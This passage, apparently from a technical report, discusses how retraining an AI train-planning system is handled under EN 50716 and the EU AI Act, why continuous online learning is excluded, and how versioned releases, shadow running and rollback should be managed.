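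EN 50716 applies in full to existing software only after a major modification. For minor changes, only its maintenance clause applies. Retraining is hard to classify because it may change every parameter in the network while leaving the planner's function as it was. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the original assessment did not foresee. The duties attached to that definition do not apply directly to railway products, but a project can take the same approach by describing future retraining in the first safety case, including the permitted data sources, the tests and the limits for each indicator, and asking the assessor to examine that plan. The project can then treat retraining that follows the plan as routine and return to the assessor only when it departs from the plan.

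This approach rules out a planner that keeps learning while it controls trains. Its behaviour could change after it passed the tests, and the evidence for every statistical bound would then have to be collected again from N = 0. Developers can collect data continuously, but they should train a separate copy and release it as a numbered version. A new version can run beside the old one for a few weeks, without controlling trains, before it takes over.

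The railway should keep the old version of the planner ready in case the new one causes trouble. Returning to the old version is safe only if it still matches the current layout, trains and interlocking data. If engineers have added a siding in the meantime, the old version may not include it, and the signallers will have to take over until a suitable version is available.
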